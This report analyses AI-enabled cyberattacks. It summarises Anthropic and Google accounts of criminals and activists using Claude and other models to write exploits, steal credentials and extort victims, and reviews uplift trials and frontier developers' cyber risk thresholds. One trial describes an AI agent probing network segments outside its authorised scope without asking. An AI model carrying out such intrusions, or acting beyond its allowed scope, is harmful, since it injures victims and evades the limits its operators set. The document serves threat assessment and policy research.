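ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude, each with its own tools and habits. One French-speaking operator searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials that developers had left exposed. Other affiliates broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, the attackers used a single token stolen from a developer to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

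The affiliates often told Claude in general terms what they wanted and let it work out the details. According to Anthropic, they may very often not have understood the victim's systems or how to find the valuable information in them. Some weren't careful about their own security. The French-speaking operator exposed the address of one of their servers and uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they extorted. If that is true, they were earning money from legal and illegal hacking at the same time, which complicates the idea that legitimate pay draws talented hackers away from crime.

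The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic does not say how much they earned.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The campaign lasted a month and ran entirely on stolen API keys, so others paid for the computing. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their list. The stolen data included donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records of people's political opinions. The activist combined some of this with older leaks and published a service on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

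Claude helped the activist write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, and the exploit worked against at least four victims. Claude also helped build the search service, which had tens of millions of rows. Anthropic presents the campaign as a case of AI turning low-level activists into advanced attackers, but says little about this activist's earlier skills. Someone who can manage a set of AI agents and judge their findings may already have been a good programmer. There is clearer evidence about the activist's resources, since one person with hardly any computing budget did work that might have taken a volunteer group months.

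Attackers are starting to treat stolen keys as a goal in themselves. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who used to attack hotel-booking and financial technology companies, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to reach it failed. A threat profile that assumes an attacker's access to AI won't change can miss this behaviour, because the attacker may use one model to try to steal a better one.

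All the cyber cases in the report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. This could mean their safeguards worked, that attackers found the older models good enough, or that some misuse went unnoticed.

### Google's evidence

Google can sometimes see evidence that Anthropic can't, because its security unit, Mandiant, examines victims' systems after an attack, whichever model the attacker used. In May 2026, Google announced that it had found the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that the attacker planned to use the exploit on a wide scale and that Google's discovery may have prevented this.

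Google's September report covers the second quarter of 2026. Its main example is an attacker, probably motivated by money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The software handled errors by itself. The attacker's identity is unsettled. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that plants malicious code in open-source software, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes the group without connecting it to the campaign.

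Most of the state-linked activity in the same report is more ordinary. An Iranian group used AI to find email addresses, research its targets and translate messages. A Chinese group used it to profile victims, write malicious software and fix problems after break-ins. A North Korean group used it to help steal cryptocurrency. Another Chinese group tried to use Google's Gemini model to design a system that would automate the early stages of an attack, but got no further than trying to build it. At that point Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, and SecurityBrief Asia summarised Google's findings as an incremental shift.

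Ten weeks later Google reported finding a server, left exposed by attackers, that ran a system of several AI agents. The system used newly released security updates to create exploits for the flaws the updates fixed, then launched the exploits without waiting for a person. Comments in the code were in Russian, and the victim data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google didn't name a group or state.

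Journalists disagreed about how much of the attack was automatic. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack with no human involvement at any stage. But the Google statement it quotes says only that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) makes only this narrower claim. The server also held scripts for later stages, including one that removed rival hackers' footholds, but that alone doesn't show that AI ran them unsupervised. Somebody had to set the system up, and the concentration on French websites suggests that somebody also chose the targets.

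The attackers called the system a "pilot" in their own notes, and neither account includes a number of victims or an estimate of the damage, so Hughes and colleagues' warning about small experiments applies. But the system had gone well beyond a laboratory demonstration, since it was running against real websites and the server held stolen data.

Attackers can also get much of the software they need ready-made. Security professionals publish AI systems for testing their clients' defences, and criminals and suspected Chinese spies have begun using these systems in real attacks. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used one such system since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. That system appeared only this year, which suggests that new attack software can spread within months.

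### What attackers delegate

In all of these cases, attackers gave the models work that is laborious and easy to check. Claude and other models scanned networks, tested credentials, wrote code and sorted stolen files. Anthropic says people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole.

How much control the attackers kept over their AI systems varied with what they had to lose. GTG-1002, a professional espionage group, made Claude wait for approval before each serious step. The lone extortionist let Claude decide how to get in, what to steal and how much ransom to demand. The operators in Google's November case let their system launch exploits unsupervised. A spy who makes a careless move may lose access to a ministry for years, whereas an extortionist can go on to the next victim. This is NIST's point about how reliable a model needs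 to be, applied to attackers, and it suggests that a threat profile should include the attacker's tolerance for mistakes. But three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Russian spies automated more of their work than this explanation would predict.

Attackers who give up control to automated systems are easier to detect. Google says that today's systems "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave traces in network traffic and code. A criminal who expects to be gone in three hours can tolerate this, but it is a serious drawback for a spy. Google expects the systems to become stealthier as they and the models improve.

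More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious break-ins in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step. A developer that looks only for fully automated attacks would miss them.

### Speed, scale and new abilities

The clearest change is in scale. One person attacked 17 organisations in a month, an activist worked through a list of 42 targets, and a third attacker went after about 30 companies in four days. Some of these numbers count attempts, and the reported success rates were modest. The activist succeeded against 14 of the 42 targets, and GTG-1002 against a handful of its 30. But an attacker who can try many victims with little effort doesn't need a high success rate.

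The evidence on speed is harder to interpret because neither company reports how long the same attackers would have taken without AI. One attack went from a stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in three hours, and a credential campaign took six. Anthropic says it tries to judge uplift by speed, scale and depth, and concludes that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is the opinion of experienced investigators, but they had no comparison group and little chance to see what each attacker could do before adopting AI.

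Whether AI has given attackers new abilities depends on the attacker. Anthropic says none of its cases relied on an entirely novel technique, and that attackers used familiar means such as stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched equipment. But it also describes an activist, and a group that included students, using AI to find or exploit undocumented flaws. Attackers have exploited unknown flaws for decades, so defenders know this kind of attack well, but a lone activist may not have been able to carry it out before. A threat profile therefore has to record what is new to the attacker it describes.

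Exploits may be getting easier to produce. According to Otto, Google counted 22 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 a month in the earlier part of the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. Better detection could explain part of the rise, and one month is little data to go on. AI has also produced many exploits that don't work. After two flaws in PHP, a common web programming language, were fixed on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most failed, and AI had probably written them.

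These cases look much more alarming than what Hughes and colleagues found on the forums they studied. Both accounts can be right, because the companies publish their most striking cases and the forums are full of ordinary criminals. Some attackers may also have moved out of the AI companies' sight. According to SiliconANGLE, Google suspects that one China-linked espionage group has run open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into.

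Neither company reports that any of these attacks disrupted critical infrastructure or cost billions of dollars. The attack that reached the most organisations was probably another by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, who used Claude to speed up a break-in at a software provider and took data from thousands of its customers. The attackers who broke into an energy company also claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers at customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as a claim and doesn't say that they tried it. They were after money, and it isn't obvious how they would have made any by tampering with the chargers. An attacker who wanted disruption, such as one of the groups that Iran backs, might have tried to use the same access to disrupt the chargers.

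## Does skill still predict how dangerous an attacker is?

Most scales for grading attackers start with skill. The lone activist and the students in Changsha don't fit those scales well, but Anthropic published their cases because they were unusual, which makes them weaker evidence about attackers in general. Better evidence comes from a larger study of banned accounts and from trials in which people attempted hacking tasks with and without AI.

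### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned others too, but the study includes only accounts with enough detail to map the user's behaviour to ATT&CK. Accounts with very little activity are unlikely to meet that condition, so the sample probably leans towards busy users.

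The researchers summarized each account's activity, identified the techniques described in the summary and matched them to the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics and 482 techniques. They also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which adds up three signals: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the user asked for, and the observed or potential impact.

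Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues wanted a score that would flag a worrying use of AI even when one signal was absent or unclear. One of their examples is an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent who accidentally produces a working, self-spreading exploit. Suppose each signal runs from 0 to 1 and this user rates 0 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.6 for potential impact. Multiplying these gives 0, while adding them gives 1.5 out of 3, or 50 on a 100-point scale. Their other example is a user who openly sets out to write malicious software and succeeds, but has no known victim.

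Guru and colleagues accept that, as a result, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. For the same reason, a determined criminal whom Claude barely helped can get the same total as a harmless tinkerer whom it helped a great deal.

### What went with a high score

Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. About 67% used it to develop malicious software and 84% to avoid detection, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was as good a sign of a high score.

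Skill was a much weaker sign of how dangerous an attacker was. When Guru and colleagues removed the skill component from the score, skill had a correlation of 0.28 with what remained, so it accounted for roughly 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was a similarly weak sign, with a correlation of 0.27. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. It also made no measurable difference whether attackers used a chat window, Claude Code or a direct connection to the model.

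The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers also shifted toward using Claude in later stages of their operations. Searches for valid accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common.

The espionage group GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to its scaffolding and conclude that the line between low-risk and high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration".

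### Is orchestration replacing skill?

The 832 accounts don't test that conclusion directly. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so their counts of techniques couldn't measure it. The argument therefore depends heavily on GTG-1002, and building that group's software took skill. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes GTG-1002's campaign as a model increasing the output of a skilled intrusion team. The case is good evidence that counting techniques is a poor way to judge an attacker, but weak evidence that an unskilled person with the same software would have been as dangerous.

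There is better evidence that scaffolding matters. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of 18 models, 67 points behind Anthropic's stronger Mythos. After Booz Allen connected Sonnet 5 to software that gave it hacking tools and kept it on task, it rivalled Mythos. But attackers can already get such software ready-made, so using it may soon no longer distinguish dangerous attackers from the rest.

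The low correlation between skill and risk may also be partly due to how the sample was selected. Anthropic can notice an account because the user is obviously skilled or because the harm is obvious, but it is likely to miss an unskilled user who does nothing serious. Leaving out such users makes skill and harm look less closely related than they are among everyone who tries to misuse Claude. Skill is also hard to judge from a user's requests, since someone who lets the model do everything may look like an expert, and random errors in judging skill push the correlation towards zero.

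The result for lateral movement has the opposite problem. Guru and colleagues say their scoring gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights. If so, attackers who use Claude for it will tend to score higher whether or not they do more damage. The study has no independent measure of damage, such as money lost or systems disabled, so its correlations don't show which attackers did the most harm.

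Better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Claude also became more capable during the year, and because the score counts the model's contribution, scores could have risen even if the same people had kept making the same requests. Guru and colleagues also say the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a larger share of a selected sample can't show that. The sample, like any one company's record of banned accounts, leaves out undetected users and people running open-weight models, for whom skill might matter most.

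### Do novices gain more than experts?

Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's abilities, while danger also depends on how skilled the attacker already was. If AI raises a novice's chance of breaking into a network from 2% to 20% and an expert's from 70% to 75%, the novice has gained more, but the expert is still much more dangerous. Trials that compare people with and without AI measure uplift. They can show whether the gap between novices and experts is narrowing, but a large gain for novices doesn't mean the gap has closed.

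*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials, which the AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run. The researchers recruited 157 people and randomly gave half of them access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants attempted three chains of hacking tasks between September 2025 and January 2026.

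On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. However, the differences in speed and most of the differences in completion rates were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. The speed comparison can also mislead because it includes only people who finished, and those who finish without AI may be unusually able.

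Novices gained most at the start of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested models with their usual safeguards and may understate what the same people could have done with an unrestricted model.

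*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference in how much AI helped novices and experts with reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each of 24 novices and 24 experts analysed two programs, one with AI and one without. The researchers graded their written explanations from 0 to 8 and divided each grade by the minutes spent to get a rate. With AI, the novices' rate rose by about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, and was no longer statistically different from the experts' rate. The experts' rate hardly changed with AI.

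These novices reported two years of experience on average, so they weren't beginners in the ordinary sense. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Basque and colleagues put the novices' unaided rate at 0.06, which would make the improvement far smaller. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and understanding a program is only one part of attacking it.

Whether novices or experts gain more from AI can also depend on the measure. Hack The Box, a security training company, held a three-day contest in November 2025 and compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. In Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%. Their speed advantage was larger in the top 5%, where they were about 4.1 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times overall. IT Brief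 New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it.

The advantage in solve rate shrinks partly because a team that already solves 60% of the challenges can't do more than 1.67 times as well. The teams also chose whether to use AI, so those that did may already have been more skilled or more committed. Hack The Box defined the elite by their rank in the contest itself, so a mediocre team with an excellent agent would count as elite. This makes the figures a poor guide to what AI does for people who were already experts.

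### Skill with AI as a substitute for skill at hacking

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) examined hacking knowledge and AI expertise separately in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They followed 41 people through a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges and gave them an assistant based on Claude. Of the participants with little hacking knowledge but high AI expertise, 64% achieved intermediate to high scores. Of those with neither, 85% solved at most one challenge. The highest scorers generally had both hacking knowledge and AI expertise.

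A possible explanation is in the logs, where people with high AI expertise succeeded in 62% of their attempts to get something done with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with low expertise. The less experienced users often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution, then asked again when the answer was wrong. They also triggered 91% of the errors caused by the model's safeguards, sometimes because they phrased harmless requests in ways that looked malicious.

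But Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by asking how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI. Someone with a high number has practised hacking as well as prompting, so the measure doesn't fully separate the two skills. The groups were also small. Because everyone in the study had access to AI, the results show who did well with the assistant but not how much it helped them.

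Experienced hackers can gain a great deal too, at least from newer tools. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. They grouped 40 people with practical experience into 20 matched pairs and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. Experts then scored each proven weakness by severity.

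Participants with AI scored 65.95 on average, and those without it scored 26.75. The person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. More importantly, 13 of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses inside the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The AI cost about 5% of the roughly $150 each participant received. But the highest score, 158, came from someone without AI, while the highest with AI was 135. Two people without AI also got into the internal network by a route that none of the participants with AI managed to use.

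Yu and colleagues also ran the agent by itself. It scored 76, above the average for people using it, but never got past the outer part of the network because it kept working on a target that yielded many small findings and no way in. People could redirect it. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one participant made it continue, and it later reached the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. This was only one unaided run, with a model that wasn't the strongest available, but it shows that a person can contribute judgement and persistence even when the model does most of the technical work.

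### When the agent needs little help

Within a month, a RAND follow-up surpassed the results of its first trial. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when processes stopped responding. Participants in the first trial had eight hours, and almost none completed the harder chains.

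Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has access to these abilities. However, they didn't repeat the trial with novices, and one model used progress that a different model had left on the target system. The targets also had no defenders to notice an attack and respond.

More computing power can also partly replace expertise. UK AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks and raised the amount of text each could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running the model. Newer models also got much further with only 10 million tokens. In the 32-step attack on the simulated company network, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6.

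These results seem to conflict with the complaints forum members were still making in July 2026 that AI tools were useless without expertise. One reason may be that a hacking challenge comes with a target and a guarantee that a solution exists, while a criminal has no such guarantee and must recognise when the model's answer is wrong. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) quotes Cisco's warning that frontier models produce plausible but false reports of software flaws so often that unreviewed output is "worthless". Cisco got better results by making the models verify their own findings, so some of this checking may be automated too.

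How much a person's skill adds therefore depends on the model. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the model needed human direction to get from the outer network to the inner one. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into AISI's hardest range without human help. The trial's network and AISI's range aren't directly comparable, but a developer that used a trial of last year's models to decide how much skill an attacker needs would probably overestimate it.

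### Which parts of a profile need to change?

Among less skilled attackers, hacking skill now predicts less about how dangerous someone is. An amateur who can get an AI agent to cooperate can attack a poorly maintained system from start to finish, so profiles that assume otherwise are out of date. Skill still matters at the upper end. The best unaided tester beat everyone who had AI, and mistakes have consequences on a defended network that they don't have in a passive test. The number of techniques an attacker uses and the choice between a chat window and a coding agent should both carry little weight.

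The trials strengthen the case for recording which models and tools an attacker can use. In RAND's work, the move from 2025 chatbots to 2026 agents mattered far more than the difference between novices and technical users. Skill with AI also belongs in a profile, because Tang and colleagues' participants got very different results with the same assistant. An attacker's persistence and computing budget become more useful to know too, although a cost of $20 would exclude few attackers.

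Most profiles pay too little attention to carelessness. Yu and colleagues told their participants which parts of the network they could attack. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI went outside those limits at least once, making 505 attempts in total, compared with two of the 20 without it, who made eight. Four people made most of the 505 attempts, but the difference remained after the researchers excluded them. In one case the agent found an extra part of the network and began testing it without asking. An attacker who uses such an agent could harm organisations they never meant to attack, as some worm writers did.

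If lack of skill stops fewer people, threat profiles have to depend more on motive. The trials and Anthropic's accounts provide little evidence about motive, because the trials' participants were volunteers with permission to attack and the banned users had already decided to act.

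## Which attackers do companies' risk thresholds and tests assume?

If hacking skill predicts less than it used to, a safety policy that relies on it may guard against the wrong people. Many AI developers have published policies with risk thresholds, levels of capability or expected harm at which the developer promises to add safeguards or withhold a model. A threshold such as "gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help" assumes a particular attacker, and so does any test of whether a model has crossed it, even if the assumption is unstated.

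Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as they stood on 21 April 2026. Five of the twelve (Anthropic, Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) described no attacker in connection with hacking.

### Seven companies' cyber thresholds

Two publications from early 2026 compare companies' thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers six of its member companies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, also covers Magic, which develops AI for programming. The table gives the thresholds as they stood in January 2026.

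| Company | Attacker named in the threshold | What the model must do to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | High: remove bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale. Critical: find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind | None | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
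| Anthropic | None | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Meta | None | Break into a well-protected company network automatically, exploit critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, or cause widespread losses through fraud |
| Microsoft | High: low-to-medium-skilled. Critical: low-skilled, or "well-resourced and expert" | High: help with highly disruptive attacks. Critical: help the novice exploit major flaws, or the expert use new strategies against hardened targets |
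| Amazon | "Moderately skilled", for example with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking | Help find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Magic | An expert, or a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing | Make it at least ten times cheaper for the expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure, or give the student a substantial chance of breaking it |

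The Frontier Model Forum concludes that its members' policies mostly aim to stop AI from lowering the barrier for unskilled attackers, and generally leave out highly skilled ones. The thresholds fit this conclusion only loosely, since four of the seven companies don't specify an attacker and Microsoft explicitly includes experts. They better fit the Forum's other finding, that most companies worry about two events: a model giving non-experts significant help, and a model carrying out a whole attack by itself. The second event also implies an attacker, someone who can state a goal but may have no hacking skill.

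Some policies mention attackers in passages outside the threshold itself. Zhang found "professional hackers" in OpenAI's policy and "well-resourced state actors" in Google DeepMind's. Jackson and colleagues list Google DeepMind among the companies concerned with highly skilled attackers, although its threshold would apply regardless of an attacker's skill. Careful readers can therefore disagree about which attackers a company has in mind.

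Magic's policy, from July 2024, is the oldest in Zhang's survey and describes its attacker most specifically. Testers could recruit a talented undergraduate and provide the time and the computing. They would still have to decide what counts as a "substantial chance", and they couldn't have the student attack a real power grid. Microsoft's "low-skilled" is less clear about whom to recruit, because it could mean someone who has never used a command line or a criminal who relies on purchased tools.

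Companies often describe attackers more precisely for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Microsoft describes a biological weapons expert as someone with a relevant PhD, and OpenAI describes a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic mentions people with undergraduate science degrees and "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Hackers may be harder to describe this way because many skilled hackers have no formal qualifications.

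### How the policies have changed

Several policies have changed since the two comparisons. The *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, still governs OpenAI's own decisions. Under it, OpenAI may not release a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at Critical needs such safeguards during development too. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements. Its second tier for cyber risk closely follows High but specifies uplift to "small organizations". The third tier repeats Critical and still doesn't specify an attacker. OpenAI doesn't define a small organisation, so the term could cover a group of three beginners or a company of forty professional spies.

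In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise its *Preparedness Framework* in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the revision to models approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and none would make its description of attackers more precise.

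Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) four days before the date of Zhang's survey, which used version 3.0. Version 3.1 adds a lower set of warning levels for some risks, including biological weapons, but not for cyber.

Meta replaced its policy in April 2026, and one change affects the assumed attacker. The old version described a model that finds flaws for much less than the price of equivalent services on the black market. In the passage Zhang quotes from the new version, the model only has to find them for "significantly less cost and/or time". The old wording assumed an attacker who could otherwise hire help, and testers could look up the price of that help.

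Anthropic also issued new policies in March and April 2026. Zhang found no cyber attacker in these versions, so the gap in the January wording remained. Microsoft and Amazon were still using their February 2025 policies.

### Why the thresholds are hard to check

Jackson and colleagues criticise the thresholds on five grounds. The policies do not define words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", so a company can interpret them differently for each model. Most policies lack a clear baseline for measuring uplift, and many compare a new model with earlier AI models, which can make a gradual rise in danger look like normal progress. The policies treat a model as either above or below the threshold and give no probabilities. They often leave unclear whether the company is assessing the model alone or a person using the model. They also concentrate on novel attacks at the expense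 of common ones.

The most important confusion for threat profiles is over who is using the model. A model might be able to automate an attack on a hardened target for an expert but not for a novice. Jackson and colleagues warn that companies may underestimate the risk if they test without experts.

OpenAI has shown that a baseline can be fixed in advance. Its second tier for biological weapons compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, but its cyber tiers set no baseline date.

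The complaint about novel attacks has held up less well. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the automated takeover of a fully patched, well-defended network as unlikely. By December, two OpenAI models had repeatedly broken into AISI's hardened range. But Anthropic's September report found no entirely novel techniques in its cases, which supports the broader point that familiar attacks deserve attention.

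Attackers can also be mislabeled after an attack. Jackson and colleagues describe the lone extortionist of 2025 as having limited technical skills, although Anthropic's account suggests otherwise. A company that relied on their description would count the case as evidence about novices.

Some policies do contain numbers. Magic's refers to a tenfold fall in cost, and Meta's to flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month to find. OpenAI's first draft, in 2023, suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. A figure like this still has to specify the operator, because a model that halves a beginner's working time may not help a professional at all.

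### The Forum's guidance on threat modelling

The Frontier Model Forum recommends a procedure that would address many of these criticisms. A company begins with the worst plausible outcomes and writes scenarios that lead to them. Each scenario specifies the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage. The company should state its assumptions about the tools, skills and resources the attack requires, and about how capable the attackers are, from novices to state-backed groups. It then identifies bottlenecks, the stages that stop most attackers, and links each scenario to tests of whether the model removes those bottlenecks.

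For cyberattacks, the Forum suggests testing whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at planning an attack, finding unknown flaws, writing complex malicious software, gaining greater access within a system and attacking a hardened target on its own. It advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Nobody has yet established which combination is sufficient.

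This guidance calls for explicit assumptions about attackers, but the thresholds of four of the six Forum members state none. The companies may keep detailed profiles internally. That would help their own staff, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a test matched the profile or whether the company changed the profile after seeing the results.

Starting with the worst outcomes can also focus attention on a few unusually capable attackers. The Forum leaves open how to treat the combined uplift to many novices, none of whom could cause a catastrophe alone.

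### Which stages does AI make cheaper?

In Google DeepMind's 2025 method, Rodriguez and colleagues assessed bottlenecks by how much time, effort and expertise each stage of an attack takes and how hard it is to repeat against many victims. They then judged where AI might reduce these demands most and designed tests for those stages. A test might record how long the task takes with the model, how often it succeeds and how much expertise the user needs.

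They compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Analysts would recalculate the cost of the same attacks for each new model, and update the set as attackers' habits changed. A final score would combine the savings, possibly with more weight on common or critical attacks.

This is more useful than a bare test score because it connects a model's abilities to what an attacker would otherwise have to spend time or money on. But the saving depends on the attacker. If a model writes a tool in ten minutes, it may save a novice a year of study and an expert an afternoon, while a gang that already owns the tool saves nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues considered a range of attackers when they chose the attacks, but a single combined score would hide these differences.

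Their main published results are also success rates, not costs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 of medium difficulty and none of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it couldn't carry out a complete attack or help significantly with a high-impact one. Today's models are far more capable, so that conclusion is of historical interest. The test's rules are still instructive because they gave the model only 30 interactions per challenge, with one command in each, and real attackers face no such limit.

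### How an assumed attacker becomes a test

Testers make assumptions about the attacker when they choose a time limit or which tools to provide. Zhang recommends making those choices explicit before the test begins. The illustrative settings below would suit two different attacker profiles.

| Setting | Novice with a free weekend | Criminal group with several months |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Two days, including time to learn the tools | Many sessions over several weeks |
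| Number of attempts | A handful | Hundreds, unless a failure would alert the victim |
| Tools | A chatbot or coding agent as sold | Custom scaffolding and professional hacking software |
| Computing budget | Tens of dollars | Thousands of dollars or more |
| Human help | A beginner who mostly follows the model's suggestions | Experienced hackers who divide the work and correct the model |
| Safeguards | On | Both on and off, because the group may find a way round them |

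Time limits need care because, as Zhang points out, people spend the first part of a test getting used to an unfamiliar environment, so a short trial may end before they are working at full speed. A real gang that uses the same systems every day wouldn't have that problem. Testers should also try to get as much out of the model as the attacker's skill with AI would allow. For a basic user they might only vary the wording of requests, while for an expert they might retrain the model.

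A test with safeguards off estimates what the model could do for someone who had got past them, while a test with safeguards on estimates what it would do for someone who couldn't. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing before adding safeguards, after adding them, and as close to release as possible, in case later training has made the model more capable. An open-weight model's developer has less reason to rely on tests with safeguards on, since a skilled user can retrain the model to remove them.

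Companies say they want realistic tests. According to Zhang, Microsoft intends to account for attackers' resources, and OpenAI tries to approximate the high end of the effort attackers would make. Version 3.1 of Google's framework calls for scaffolding and computing power that match the systems people are likely to build. Zhang objects that realism depends on the attacker. If a company doesn't say which attacker it is imitating, nobody can check whether it gave the model, say, five attempts because that attacker could make only five or because the testers were short of time.

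### One model, different verdicts

Suppose a model succeeds in 3% of its attempts at some attack and each attempt costs $10. A company considers a model too dangerous if an attacker using it has at least a 50% chance of success. An amateur with $50 can make five attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, so the model passes. A gang with $1,000 can make 100 attempts, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, so the model fails. A spy who would be discovered after one failure has only a 3% chance, despite having far more money than either.

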